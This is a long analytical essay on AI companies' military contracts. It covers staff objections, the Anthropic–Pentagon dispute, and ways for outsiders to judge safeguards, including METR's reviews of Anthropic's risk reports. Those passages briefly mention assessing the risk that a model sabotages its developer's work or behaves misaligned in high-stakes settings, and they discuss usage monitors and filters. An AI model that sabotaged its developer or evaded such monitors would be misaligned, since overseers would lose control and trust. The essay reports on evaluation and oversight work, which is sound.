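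Later research suggests that companies now take this work more seriously but still give it low priority. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how ethics teams use training and documentation to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams. The fullest account, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 of people working in industry. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts improvised. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and oversight boards. One of the reviewed studies interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

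Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Staff described teams with too few people and too little time, and some feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, but these findings are not favorable to the industry.

The review has more evidence on what companies do than on whether it helps. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews and only two that used controlled experiments. Much of the research also concerns fairness, explanations and documentation. A fairness team can test the product itself, but reviewers of a classified contract may never see how the customer uses it.

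The review also found that teams invested more in responsible AI once customers asked for it. In one study, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support when customers visibly wanted it. This should worry staff who object to military sales, because a military customer may well ask for a model that refuses fewer requests.

### When calming people is legitimate

A manager can reasonably try to calm her staff by explaining why she signed a contract. They may have the facts wrong and believe, for example, that a model will steer missiles when it will only translate repair manuals. Her explanation is fair to them if it gives them what they need to disagree with her, such as the wording of the contract. Google did something like this in 2018 when it hosted debates on Maven with speakers from both sides, though it also gave staff a false figure for the contract's value.

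Staff who accept an explanation haven't necessarily been fooled. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's memo lost him sympathy among people who had broadly supported Anthropic. Critics pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees he described as needing to be placated had signed letters backing his red lines. Meyer and Rowan also thought the confidence an organisation builds through its rituals is "in no way fraudulent". They suggested it may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best when the official rules don't suit the work.

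Security can also require secrecy. A supplier can't tell thousands of employees which operations use its model, and it may have to negotiate privately to have any chance of winning concessions. But this justifies less secrecy than Google's staff faced. The Pentagon publicly named Google and seven other suppliers on 1 May 2026, four days after the press reported the Gemini deal, so the agreement's existence can't have been a lasting military secret.

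A body that starts as a symbol can also gain power. Some of Edelman's readers have made a related point about civil rights. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that turning a legal duty into a management routine isn't always bad for equality at work, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. OpenAI's safety committee at first included the chief executive, but within four months he had left it and the board had given it the power to delay a release. Once a committee exists, its members can ask for more authority, and abolishing it would embarrass the company. That protection is limited, though, since OpenAI still disbanded its superalignment team.

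Ali and colleagues heard that ethics reviews went best when they began early, while a team could still easily change its plans, and several of their interviewees wanted executives to make early review compulsory. Laws can also compel some of this work. Deng and colleagues found that staff often won support for their work by arguing that the company needed it to sell in a regulated market. Staff who object to military contracts can rarely use this argument, because EU and California AI laws largely exclude lawful military uses.

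## Should staff have a say over how customers use AI?

Staff who oppose a lawful military use of AI are asking their company to impose a limit that no legislature has set. Critics call this undemocratic, and supporters answer that nobody has to build what they think is wrong. The two sides often argue about different things, because staff can want three different kinds of influence.

### Refusal, persuasion and veto

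Suppose an army asks an AI company to adapt its model for ranking targets, and Priya, one of the engineers, objects. She can decline to work on the project. She can try to persuade the company not to sell, or to sell only on certain conditions. Or she can seek the power to stop a strike the army has already decided on, for example by switching off the model. Only the last would give her a veto over the state. If she does either of the first two, the army can still use another supplier or do without AI.

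Nearly all the staff campaigns at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI relied on persuasion. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, nevertheless accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power" over military operations, in a post that Judge Rita Lin's August order quotes in full. The Pentagon said that under Anthropic's proposal, the army would have to call the company during a battle to get an exception, and that would come close to a veto. But a written limit that the customer can reject before signing is an ordinary condition of sale, and Lin noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

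Critics make four main objections to staff influence, and they don't apply equally to all three kinds.

| Objection | Refusing a task | Persuading the employer | Veto over the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody elected the engineers** | No force | Weak, unless the leading suppliers refuse together | Strong |
| **Staff see few of the facts** | Weak | Strong on military judgments, weak on a model's faults | Strong |
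| **A supplier may withdraw in wartime** | Weak, if colleagues can do the work | Strong after signing, weaker before | Strong |
| **A less careful firm will take the work** | Weak, if the engineer's reason is her own conscience | Depends on the rival | None, since a veto would stop the rival too |

### Elected officials and unelected engineers

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the democratic argument against giving staff a say in *Policy decisions should be made by elected representatives, not Silicon Valley* (Washington Post, 2019), published after Google had left Project Maven. He objected to "unelected engineers running global businesses" taking decisions away from officials and judges. His colleague Beiermeister gave a reason in a 2019 interview with Fortune, saying that a democracy should be "self-correcting". Voters who dislike a policy can replace the government, but they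 can't vote out Google's staff.

This is a convincing argument against a veto. If an elected government orders a lawful strike, an engineer in California shouldn't be able to call it off. The argument is much less convincing against staff trying to persuade their employer, because winning an election doesn't entitle a government to every company's services. Karp accepted this, writing that "No company should have to work for the government" and that he had no problem with Google's workers objecting. He blamed the executives who gave way, and complained of companies that take lucrative government contracts while refusing other government work. He seems to have wanted companies to serve the government fully or not at all. But he didn't explain why democracy would require a company that sells email to a ministry to help with drones as well.

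Karp also compared Google's executives with young marines, who do their jobs even when they disagree with a mission. But marines chose to join a fighting force, while many of Google's engineers joined to work on search or maps. *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that his later advice to employees who were uneasy about military contracts was "Don't work here". So even Karp accepts that people may refuse to take part, as long as they do it by leaving.

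Companies also routinely choose their customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) reports that Karp had said he repeatedly "walked away" from contracts he found unethical. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei says his company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision suited the US government, so it drew no complaints about unelected executives. It is hard to see why turning away a customer would be undemocratic only when the Pentagon dislikes the reasons.

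The democratic argument becomes stronger when suppliers act together. If every leading AI company refused the same use, as the staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" hoped, the companies would have something close to a veto over it. The government could still fight back. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. In March 2026, Karp predicted that companies which destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the military would be nationalised, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*.

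Yet Karp himself has said that Silicon Valley "should have a consortium" to decide what it will and won't do for domestic agencies, as Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. He would give the Department of War "wide license" because it faces people trying to kill American soldiers. That may be a good reason to treat war differently, but it isn't based on democratic accountability, since the domestic agencies answer to the same elected president.

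### What engineers know

In his post ordering agencies to drop Anthropic, President Trump said its leaders "have no idea what the real World is all about". The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) makes the point more carefully. Combat changes quickly, and AI strike systems in Ukraine have achieved engagement rates three to four times higher. Nobody can foresee the next war, so the military wants to avoid restrictions written in advance, and an engineer is badly placed to judge which restrictions would hamper a commander.

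An employee doesn't have to understand a battle to know that the model makes mistakes. Amodei told an interviewer, in a clip broadcast by WBUR (2026), that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that their makers have not solved. In an email to the Pentagon, which Lin quotes, he said that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's expertise. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) likewise reads the company's limit on weapons as a claim about what is technically safe, not a denial that such weapons could be useful.

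An engineer may know that a model tends to mistake ambulances for army trucks when the buyer doesn't. People could die if she keeps quiet, so she has a duty to speak up, and her company has good reason to listen. But that doesn't settle who decides what to do after the warning. A commander may accept a model that is wrong one time in 20 because exhausted analysts are wrong more often. Sam Altman made a similar distinction for OpenAI's staff between advising on the technology and deciding on strikes.

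The argument that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons also gets weaker as models improve, so people who would oppose these weapons even if they worked perfectly need another reason. One, quoted by Salon (2026), is that constitutional protections rely on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". A government that wanted to fire on its own citizens would need many soldiers to cooperate, and some would refuse, but a swarm of drones might carry out the order. Engineers have no special authority on this question, but they can argue about it as well as anyone because it doesn't depend on secret facts.

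The case for limits on surveillance is partly technical and partly political. The people who build the models may notice before legislators do how much more information AI can extract from bought data. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a technical fault. Whether the government should be free to analyse bought data at all is a political question. Critics can fairly reply that Congress should fill gaps in the law, but until it does, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision largely with the agency that wants the data.

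### Suppliers that might withdraw

Armed forces need equipment that will still work if its makers come to oppose a war. After Maven, some Pentagon officials feared that Google would drop out again. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology is a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. In the appeals court ruling against Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

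Anthropic's staff could not have caused such a failure by protesting, because the company had no access to installed models. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the department tests any replacement before using it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government also didn't consistently treat the company as too risky to rely on. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, within weeks of the blacklisting.

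Katsas had a stronger argument about limits inside the model. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) distinguishes particular tasks that Anthropic has disabled, such as making biological weapons, from its training of Claude on general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm. A supplier can tell a buyer which tasks are disabled, but it can't list everything a model might refuse on principle, and testing won't find every case. So a military customer has a legitimate interest in learning what the model is likely to refuse before buying it, and in having time to switch.

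Staff can argue against a military contract before the company signs it without putting any soldier at risk, but demanding an immediate withdrawal during a war may endanger soldiers. Most of Google's staff, however, learned of Maven only after the company had signed. When a company keeps a deal secret from its staff, it delays their objections until they can do the military the most harm.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

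A commentary in Fortune (2026) says the heads of the big AI companies are trapped by this thought, and that they are right. In PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company’s AI tech*, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because Google, Meta and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses.

The claim is often true, but refusing may still make a difference. Suppose an agency wants to spend a year screening 10,000 people a month for suspects, using purchased location data. A careful company's software would wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. The company's staff persuade it to refuse, and the agency turns to a rival.

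| Supplier | People screened in the year | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The careful company | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| A rival that is just as good and ready at once | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| A rival that needs four months to prepare | 80,000 | 800 |
| A rival that charges 25% more, on the same budget | 96,000 | 960 |
| A rival with three times the error rate | 120,000 | 3,600 |
| A rival that is four months late, with three times the error rate | 80,000 | 2,400 |

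Someone else does the work in every case, but the refusal still has an effect unless the rival is equally good and ready at once. The late and careless rival screens 40,000 fewer people but wrongly flags 1,200 more, so the refusal helped if staff opposed the screening itself and made things worse if they feared mistakes.

Over five years, the delay would matter less and the errors more. The careless rival would start late and so screen 560,000 people instead of 600,000, but it would wrongly flag 16,800 of them instead of 6,000. Staff might still think the delay worthwhile if it gave Congress time to pass a law.

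Suppliers do differ in practice. Before Hegseth met Amodei in February, a defence official explained the department's difficulty with Anthropic by saying "they are that good" (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to step in within days, but the department gave itself six months to replace Claude. Gioino pointed out that Palantir, too, would face a costly mid-contract rebuild of its platform around other models.

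This argument also conflicts with critics' complaint about a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and three days later accused Anthropic of seizing a veto. But Anthropic had no veto if the Pentagon could easily replace it.

People who argue that a careful company should keep working with the Pentagon assume it can remain careful after signing a contract. Anthropic could have kept its contract only by giving up the two limits that set it apart. Staying might still have done some good if Claude made fewer mistakes than rival models, but the Pentagon would have been free to use Claude for anything lawful.

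Karp makes an international version of the argument. He told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build such tools, but he was certain that they would. This is a reason for the United States to have military AI, but not for any particular company to supply it. If another American firm can take over at once, a refusal doesn't help China. If the replacement is slower or worse, the refusal may weaken the armed forces, but then refusing does change something. The argument also doesn't justify Pentagon surveillance of Americans.

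An engineer who thinks it is wrong to build a weapon can reject the replacement argument altogether, because she is claiming only that she won't build the weapon herself, not that her refusal will prevent it.

### Limits that belong to states

Some critics of the Pentagon don't want companies to set the limits either. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that corporations could make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". She meant both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails that constrain a state's use of it.

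Suppose a company trains its model to refuse to add hospitals to a target list but to allow power stations. Its engineers have made a judgment about the laws of war, which make states and their armed forces responsible for protecting civilians. Another company may set different limits, and either can change them in its next version without telling the public. Letting staff decide instead of executives wouldn't solve this problem.

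Khlaaf's criticism resembles Hegseth's but doesn't lead to his conclusion. If the state is responsible for limits, it has to set some, and a promise to use AI for any lawful purpose adds none. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues for legislation. Some elected officials already want stricter rules. On the day of the blacklisting, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) insisted in a letter to Hegseth that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands".

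Staff could reasonably argue that their company should keep a limit on customers' use of AI until Congress has considered the question. They would then have to accept that Congress might permit something they oppose. If it did, they could still refuse to work on it and criticise the law, but they could no longer say that nobody with democratic authority had decided.

### What the public and AI workers think

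Most Americans support limits on military AI, and more want companies to be able to set those limits than want the military to have full access, though the level of support depends on the question. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the blacklisting. In it, 67 per cent agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. When asked to choose, 53 per cent favoured letting AI companies restrict uses and 29 per cent favoured requiring them to give the military full access.

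Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March and included a compromise among the possible answers. It found that 42 per cent thought the company should decide, 23 per cent wanted the two sides to work something out, and 17 per cent said the military should be able to use any important American technology. On the Anthropic dispute itself, Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 per cent to 4, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic, by 44 to 35. One voter who disagreed with Anthropic compared it to a fork maker forbidding customers to use its forks right-handed.

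These results weaken the claim that engineers are imposing an eccentric morality on the country. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also weakens it. But the questions were about companies, not their employees, and people who trust neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic might not want employees to decide by petition. In the Morning Consult survey, only 14 per cent named AI companies as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, the same share as the military, while 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute. In a Blue Rose Research poll cited in Fortune's commentary, 66 per cent supported citizen panels to help set the rules for AI.

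There is much less evidence about AI workers, and no representative survey of their views on military customers seems to exist. The letters show only that some of them object. People who approve of military work rarely organise petitions, and people who object may be afraid to sign one. The number who sign or stay silent therefore does not show what most staff think.

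## How an outsider can tell a reassurance from a safeguard

When a company announces a new limit on its AI, its staff, like everyone else, have to judge it from a blog post, a few clauses and whatever has leaked. Most of the company's own engineers are outsiders in this sense, because they see neither the contract nor the customer's requests.

### Six questions to ask

Suppose a company sells a border agency a model for translating travellers' documents, and promises its own staff that officers won't use the model to single out people by religion. Six questions can help an outsider judge whether that promise protects any travellers.

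1. Does the measure pick up the fact that separates allowed from forbidden use? An officer may want a letter translated to check an address, or to find out which mosque the writer attends. The request looks the same either way, so a filter that reads only the request can't help. An inspector who sees what the officer does with the translation can.
2. Who decides a dispute? The agency might say that it records religion only to help persecuted minorities. If its own lawyers have the last word on whether that breaks the promise, the promise rules out only what they are willing to rule out.
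3. Can one party change it alone? A company is most tempted to drop a limit when a lot of money or a government's goodwill depends on it. If it needs someone else's consent, or even has to give its staff notice, dropping the limit becomes slower and more public.
4. Would anyone outside learn of a breach? The company could lose its staff's approval if a breach came out, and the agency could lose its supplier. If only those two know, both have a reason to keep quiet.
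5. What follows a breach? A company that can only end the whole contract may overlook a small breach, because acting on it would cost the company a customer. It is more likely to act if it can suspend one office's account for a month.
6. Has it ever stopped or altered a sale? The other answers describe how a measure should work, while a past case shows that it did. A new measure has had no time to build a record, and a good one may deter misuse so well that nobody has to invoke it. But if a review has approved 50 sales without changing any of them, it is hard to take seriously.

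Good answers to some of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose the company's monitor detects 80 per cent of forbidden uses, half of its warnings reach a manager who can act, and the manager acts on half of those. The company then stops 20 per cent of forbidden uses. A manager who always acted would raise this to 40 per cent. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 25 per cent, though a company with many good engineers will probably be tempted to work on the monitor instead.

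### Five measures compared

The table applies the questions to five measures from the earlier cases. "Unknown" means the text or record needed to answer the question is secret.

| | Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Microsoft's second review, 2025 | OpenAI's layered safeguards, 2026 | Google's "should not" clause, 2026 | Google's drone-swarm review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picks up the deciding fact?** | Partly: a contract's stated purpose, but not later use | Mostly: storage records and staff emails, but not the recordings | Unknown | Unknown; probably not | Yes: the purpose was obvious |
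| **Who decides a dispute?** | Google | Microsoft | The Pentagon on its own rules; OpenAI on its filters, by its account | The Pentagon, on the reported terms | Google |
| **Can one party change it alone?** | Yes: Google did in 2025 | Yes: Microsoft could restore the services | Partly: the Pentagon can rewrite its policies, though OpenAI says this wouldn't loosen the limits | Not the wording, but Google must adjust its filters on request | Yes: Google |
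| **Would outsiders learn of a breach?** | Only from a leak | Only from a leak, in the known case | Unknown | Unknown; probably only from a leak | Only from a leak |
| **What follows a breach?** | Nothing specified | Microsoft can cut off services | OpenAI may end the contract | Unknown; legal experts see no enforceable duty | Unknown |
| **Has it stopped or altered a sale?** | Perhaps: the Pentagon's cloud contract | Yes: some services to one unit | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently: Google withdrew |

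Microsoft's review has the clearest result, since a customer lost services it had been using. But it was a single investigation that started with evidence from reporters, so it doesn't show that Microsoft would find another such archive on its own.

Google's two measures from 2026 differ most on the first question. The Next Web reports that the drone contest called for software that would turn spoken words such as "left" into instructions for a swarm. A reviewer could therefore judge the project from the proposal, but the uses that the "should not" clause covers arise only after the sale.

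OpenAI's safeguards have the most unknowns, and these don't count as failures. The oversight section that the government blacked out could contain good answers to several of the questions. But OpenAI's public answer on breaches is thin. It describes no remedy short of ending the contract, and adds, "We don't expect that to happen."

### What a costly refusal proves

Outsiders who can't inspect a measure may still learn something about the company behind it. The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can't see how able an applicant is and have to infer it from education. In his model, employers can learn about ability from a degree even if it taught nothing useful, but only if less able people find it harder to get.

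Suppose half of all AI companies are serious about preventing forbidden uses and half are not. Publishing a set of principles takes little effort, so 90 per cent of the serious companies and 80 per cent of the others do it. Refusing a large contract is expensive, and a company that isn't serious gets nothing it values in return. Thirty per cent of the serious companies have done it at some point, and 3 per cent of the others. These invented figures show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ in how well they identify serious companies. The table applies them to 100 companies of each type.

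| What staff see | Serious companies | Other companies | Chance that the company is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes principles | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| It doesn't publish principles | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| It has refused a costly sale | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| It has never refused a costly sale | 70 | 97 | 42% |

Of the 170 companies that publish principles, 90 are serious, so staff who first gave a company a 50 per cent chance of being serious learn almost nothing from its principles, and their estimate rises only to 53 per cent. Of the 33 companies that have refused a lucrative sale, 30 are serious, so learning of such a refusal would raise the same estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

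Not publishing principles is stronger evidence against a company than publishing them is in its favor, because nearly every company manages something so easy. A company would need about 20 such easy measures to persuade its staff as much as one costly refusal does, and only if each measure told them something new. In practice, a company that publishes principles will probably also appoint a committee and hold a training day, so even 20 measures would prove less than one refusal.

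Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a costly signal. Whether a signal is costly depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided, and Anthropic could not count on the new customers who rewarded it afterwards.

Such a signal is evidence only about the company, and a serious company can still have a weak measure. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic had given up a contract over its red lines, but when Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

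A measure that a company adopts only to calm its staff may still work. OpenAI added its new wording on surveillance within days of a public backlash, and placating people was plainly part of the purpose. The lawyer Charlie Bullock still judged it a significant improvement. The clause would restrict the Pentagon equally whatever the negotiators' motives were. Motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do in a situation that no rule covers yet.

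Outsiders may also be unable to see a real refusal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google officially blamed "resourcing" for leaving the drone contest. According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, a spokesperson also said that Google wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective". The ethics review may not have been the only cause, since Google may also have been short of engineers, but its public statements gave no sign that ethics was a factor at all.

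Suppose companies hide two out of every three refusals. Staff would then see refusals at only ten of the 100 serious companies and one of the 100 others. A visible refusal would be as convincing as before, but a company with no visible refusal would have a 48 per cent chance of being serious, close to the 50 per cent staff started with. Staff should therefore conclude very little from never having heard of a refusal.

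### Where the evidence comes from

A company that publishes part of a contract chooses which part, but the published text is still worth reading closely because companies' summaries describe stronger protections than the contracts contain. An outsider can compare the summary with the clause and list the qualifying words that appear only in the clause. On OpenAI's page these include "independently", "unconstrained" and "intentionally", and the main disputes over the agreement have been about what such words allow.

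Freedom-of-information requests can produce documents that neither side picked for publication. The Intercept got its 400 pages by suing, with help from a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They showed that all four suppliers had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and could receive briefings on military missions and threats in return, which no company had advertised. The companies signed these contracts in July 2025, and the public read them 14 months later. The government had removed descriptions of new products, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Officials can also release the wrong version, as they say they did with the OpenAI contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". These requests apply only to government bodies, so they are little use when the customer is private.

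Lawsuits force people to answer questions they would rather avoid. Anthropic's case in California made public the Pentagon's private reasons for blacklisting the company. It also revealed that Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores its own monitor produced, a fact that weakens the company's position and that it had little reason to disclose. But a case reveals only what the parties need to fight it. Judges are also answering a legal question, and two courts reached opposite results on the same dispute, so a ruling for or against a supplier is a poor guide to whether its safeguards work.

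Resignation letters are somewhat credible by Spence's reasoning, since people who give up a good job to say something probably believe it. Employees who stay can also take a risk by criticizing the company. Nolan reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted under his own name that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Still, a sincere employee may know little about the contract. Even after months of campaigning against Google's classified Gemini deal, Alex Turner had to guess where the company would install the servers. Colleagues with security clearances may know more, but they can't put it in a letter.

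Independent lawyers can correct a company's reading of its own contract, as Bullock did with OpenAI and Google. A lawyer with the full contract can say what it requires, but someone else has to find out whether the customer complies. It also matters who hires the lawyer and who receives the findings. Microsoft paid for both of its reviews, and campaigners were still asking for the full results a year later.

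The remaining option is to let outsiders into the company. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, argued for independent assessment after the Pentagon's suppliers agreed to forecast the risks of their own models, which she told The Intercept was a conflict of interest. Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most companies have, and its dealings with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, show how much this access can achieve when the company controls what the public sees.

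### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times before it got deep access. In March 2026 it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. It said that four of the removals protected intellectual property. METR (2026) examined whether the removals were fair given the public's interest in transparency, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. It found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. Because METR had read the passages, an outsider could tell the public whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them were true.

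Another review that October had weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto weakens even a review that the company leaves alone, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

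Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) appeared five days before that review, but after the reviewers had taken it on. It announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators need to be independent, and so shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

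METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

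Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 times that rate could therefore determine whether the company had reached a threshold it set itself.

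On 5 November METR published two reviews. In one, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

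METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions of the August risk report side by side. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but an outsider needed the private version to see how much doubt Anthropic had left out.

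Readers can't check much of the evidence for METR's main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and used this right on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

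Readers can examine the evidence that was published. METR's main public measure combines scores from many benchmarks, and puts the recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The public evidence alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic has sped up that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not establish this either.

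Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is respectable, especially to people who think AI development is already too fast. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details would help competitors and let critics test the company's claims. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

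Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI's superalignment team had complained of being short of computing power for its safety work. An outside check of how Anthropic divided its computing power would have given staff and the public better evidence of the company's priorities than any statement of principles.

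METR was frank about the pressures on its own independence. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. Even an evaluator that owns no shares in a company and takes no fee from it still depends on the company for access that it badly wants.

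METR's work does well on the first of the six questions because its staff saw most of the relevant facts, though they worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models themselves. METR decided its own conclusions, and outsiders learned of at least one disagreement. But Anthropic alone could narrow the inquiry or withhold the evidence, and nothing in the arrangement required the company to slow down if METR's findings were bad.

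In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's reviews came out between the two statements and may have hastened the change, but Anthropic was already moving towards that position. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, had concluded from the public version that the company had met the threshold.

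Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to competitors or relying on the company's goodwill.

A similar check on military use would be harder to arrange. Anthropic could let METR in because the research happens inside the company. An evaluator checking whether the Pentagon respects a red line would also need security clearances, access to the customer's application and the Pentagon's permission to publish a conclusion. No AI company has publicly described such an arrangement. The evaluator could avoid revealing operations by publishing only whether it saw enough to judge and whether it found a breach.
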